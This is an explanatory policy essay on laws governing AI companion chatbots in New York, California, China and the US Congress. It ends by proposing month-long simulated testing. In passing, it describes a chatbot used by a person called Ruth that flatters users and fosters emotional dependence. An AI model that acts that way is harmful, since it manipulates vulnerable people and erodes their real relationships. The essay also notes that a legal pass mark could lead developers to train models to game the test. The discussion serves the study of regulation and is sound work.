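New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), followed on 1 January 2026. Both define companion chatbots partly by long use. SB 243 describes a companion chatbot as able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a general-purpose chatbot that also meets social needs is probably covered.

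The duties, however, mostly concern single conversations. Both states require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. New York requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of continuing use that the chatbot is not human. California requires similar reminders only for users the operator knows are minors, and these must also suggest taking a break.

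Ruth would have seen few if any of these reminders, because her sixty sessions averaged about 17 turns each and would rarely, if ever, have lasted three hours. In New York, someone who talked to a chatbot for half an hour every night for a year might never get a reminder, though a novelist who spent one afternoon using it to work on a plot would.

From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports can't contain personal information. This protects privacy, but it also means that a service that referred 10,000 people once each would report the same number as one that referred 100 people 100 times each. The state could not tell from the reports that the second service had a much more serious problem with long use.

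The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, says that it was meant to address "emotional manipulation risks". But the law bans neither sycophancy nor efforts to make users dependent, so a company could give every required notice and still run the chatbot that Ruth used. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this could lead to significant damages claims.

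California nearly adopted a stricter standard in another bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, since almost any chatbot is foreseeably capable of a bad reply at some low rate. A workable version would have to set an acceptable rate.

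### China's rules on human-like services

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The measures address harm from long-term use more directly than any of the Western laws. Providers must not cater to users so excessively that users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships are damaged. Providers also must not make replacing social contact a goal of the service.

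Providers must monitor safety throughout the life of a service and be able to warn users about excessive dependence. When a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must prominently remind them that the content comes from AI. Providers must also remind all users about usage time after each two hours of continuous use. If a user is clearly in a life-threatening crisis, the provider must step in and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

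Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must also assess safety before launching a service and again when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. Major technical changes can trigger another assessment. Each assessment covers how long people use the service and how it handles users in crisis. The rules do not specify how long a test should last or require providers to check whether users are lonelier after a month than before. A lenient official might accept a submission of average session lengths and single-turn results.

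*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares a draft of China's rules with the New York and California laws. According to the paper, American law leaves adults to decide what relationships they want with AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their ties with other people. The Chinese approach suits gradual harm better, but it gives officials more say over private life. The rules also prohibit content that conflicts with "core socialist values".

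The scope of the rules is also uncertain. They exempt question-answering services and work assistants that do not involve continuing emotional interaction, so a chatbot like Ruth's might qualify for the exemption in week one and lose it by week three. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) criticises the definitions, argues that the rules should consider users' mental state when identifying vulnerable groups, and calls for risk testing in advance.

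To notice dependence, a provider has to track each user across sessions, and alerting an emergency contact by mistake could reveal something the user had told nobody. Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the draft could impose significant new compliance burdens. The fines are small by comparison, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone has been harmed, so the power to shut down a service is a stronger incentive.

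### The FTC inquiry and bills in Congress

On 11 September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to provide information about companion chatbots. It asked how they measure, test and monitor harm to children before and after release. The orders require the companies to describe any testing they do, but don't require them to test. They also don't imply that any company broke the law, because the FTC can use this power just to study an industry.

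No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *It's Time for Accountability*, 30 November 2026). Senators introduced two relevant bills in autumn 2025. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over unsafe designs or missing warnings. The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for minors and require regular reminders that a chatbot is not human. Either bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

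Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care that would require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, evaluate their products for such harm and publish the results. The group argues that such a law would probably have led OpenAI to discover that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. That is a good argument for mandatory testing, but a short test could find the same fault. Companies could meet the duty with short tests unless the law or a regulator specified tests over many sessions. The proposal would also leave out adults such as Ruth and Allan Brooks.

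### Should the law require a month-long test?

| Rule | Applies from | Main effect on companion chatbots | Testing over weeks required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually none | Arguably, for the few that are covered |
| EU manipulation ban | February 2025 | No manipulation that causes significant harm | Not expressly |
| EU product liability | Products released after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for defects | No, but it would help find defects |
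| New York | November 2025 | Notices and crisis protocol | No |
| California | January 2026 | Notices and crisis protocol, with reports from July 2027 | No |
| China | July 2026 | Ban on inducing dependence, safety assessments, monitoring | Monitoring yes, but no set test length |
| FTC inquiry | September 2025 | Seven companies must answer questions | No |

A legislature could close this gap by requiring developers to simulate a month of use before each major release. The cost would be modest for OpenAI but might be too high for a start-up, so the rule could apply only above a certain number of users, as some of China's assessment duties do. Simulating users would also avoid most of the privacy problems of monitoring real ones.

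Deciding what counts as a pass is harder, because nobody yet knows whether better scores in simulation mean less harm to real people. A legal pass mark would therefore give developers a reason to train their models for the test, whether or not that helped anyone.

For now, a better rule would require large developers to run long tests and give regulators the full results, without setting a pass mark. Regulators could compare those results with complaints, hospital data and trials, and set a threshold if the scores predicted harm. The requirement would stop developers from protecting themselves by not testing, though they would object that plaintiffs could use the results against them.
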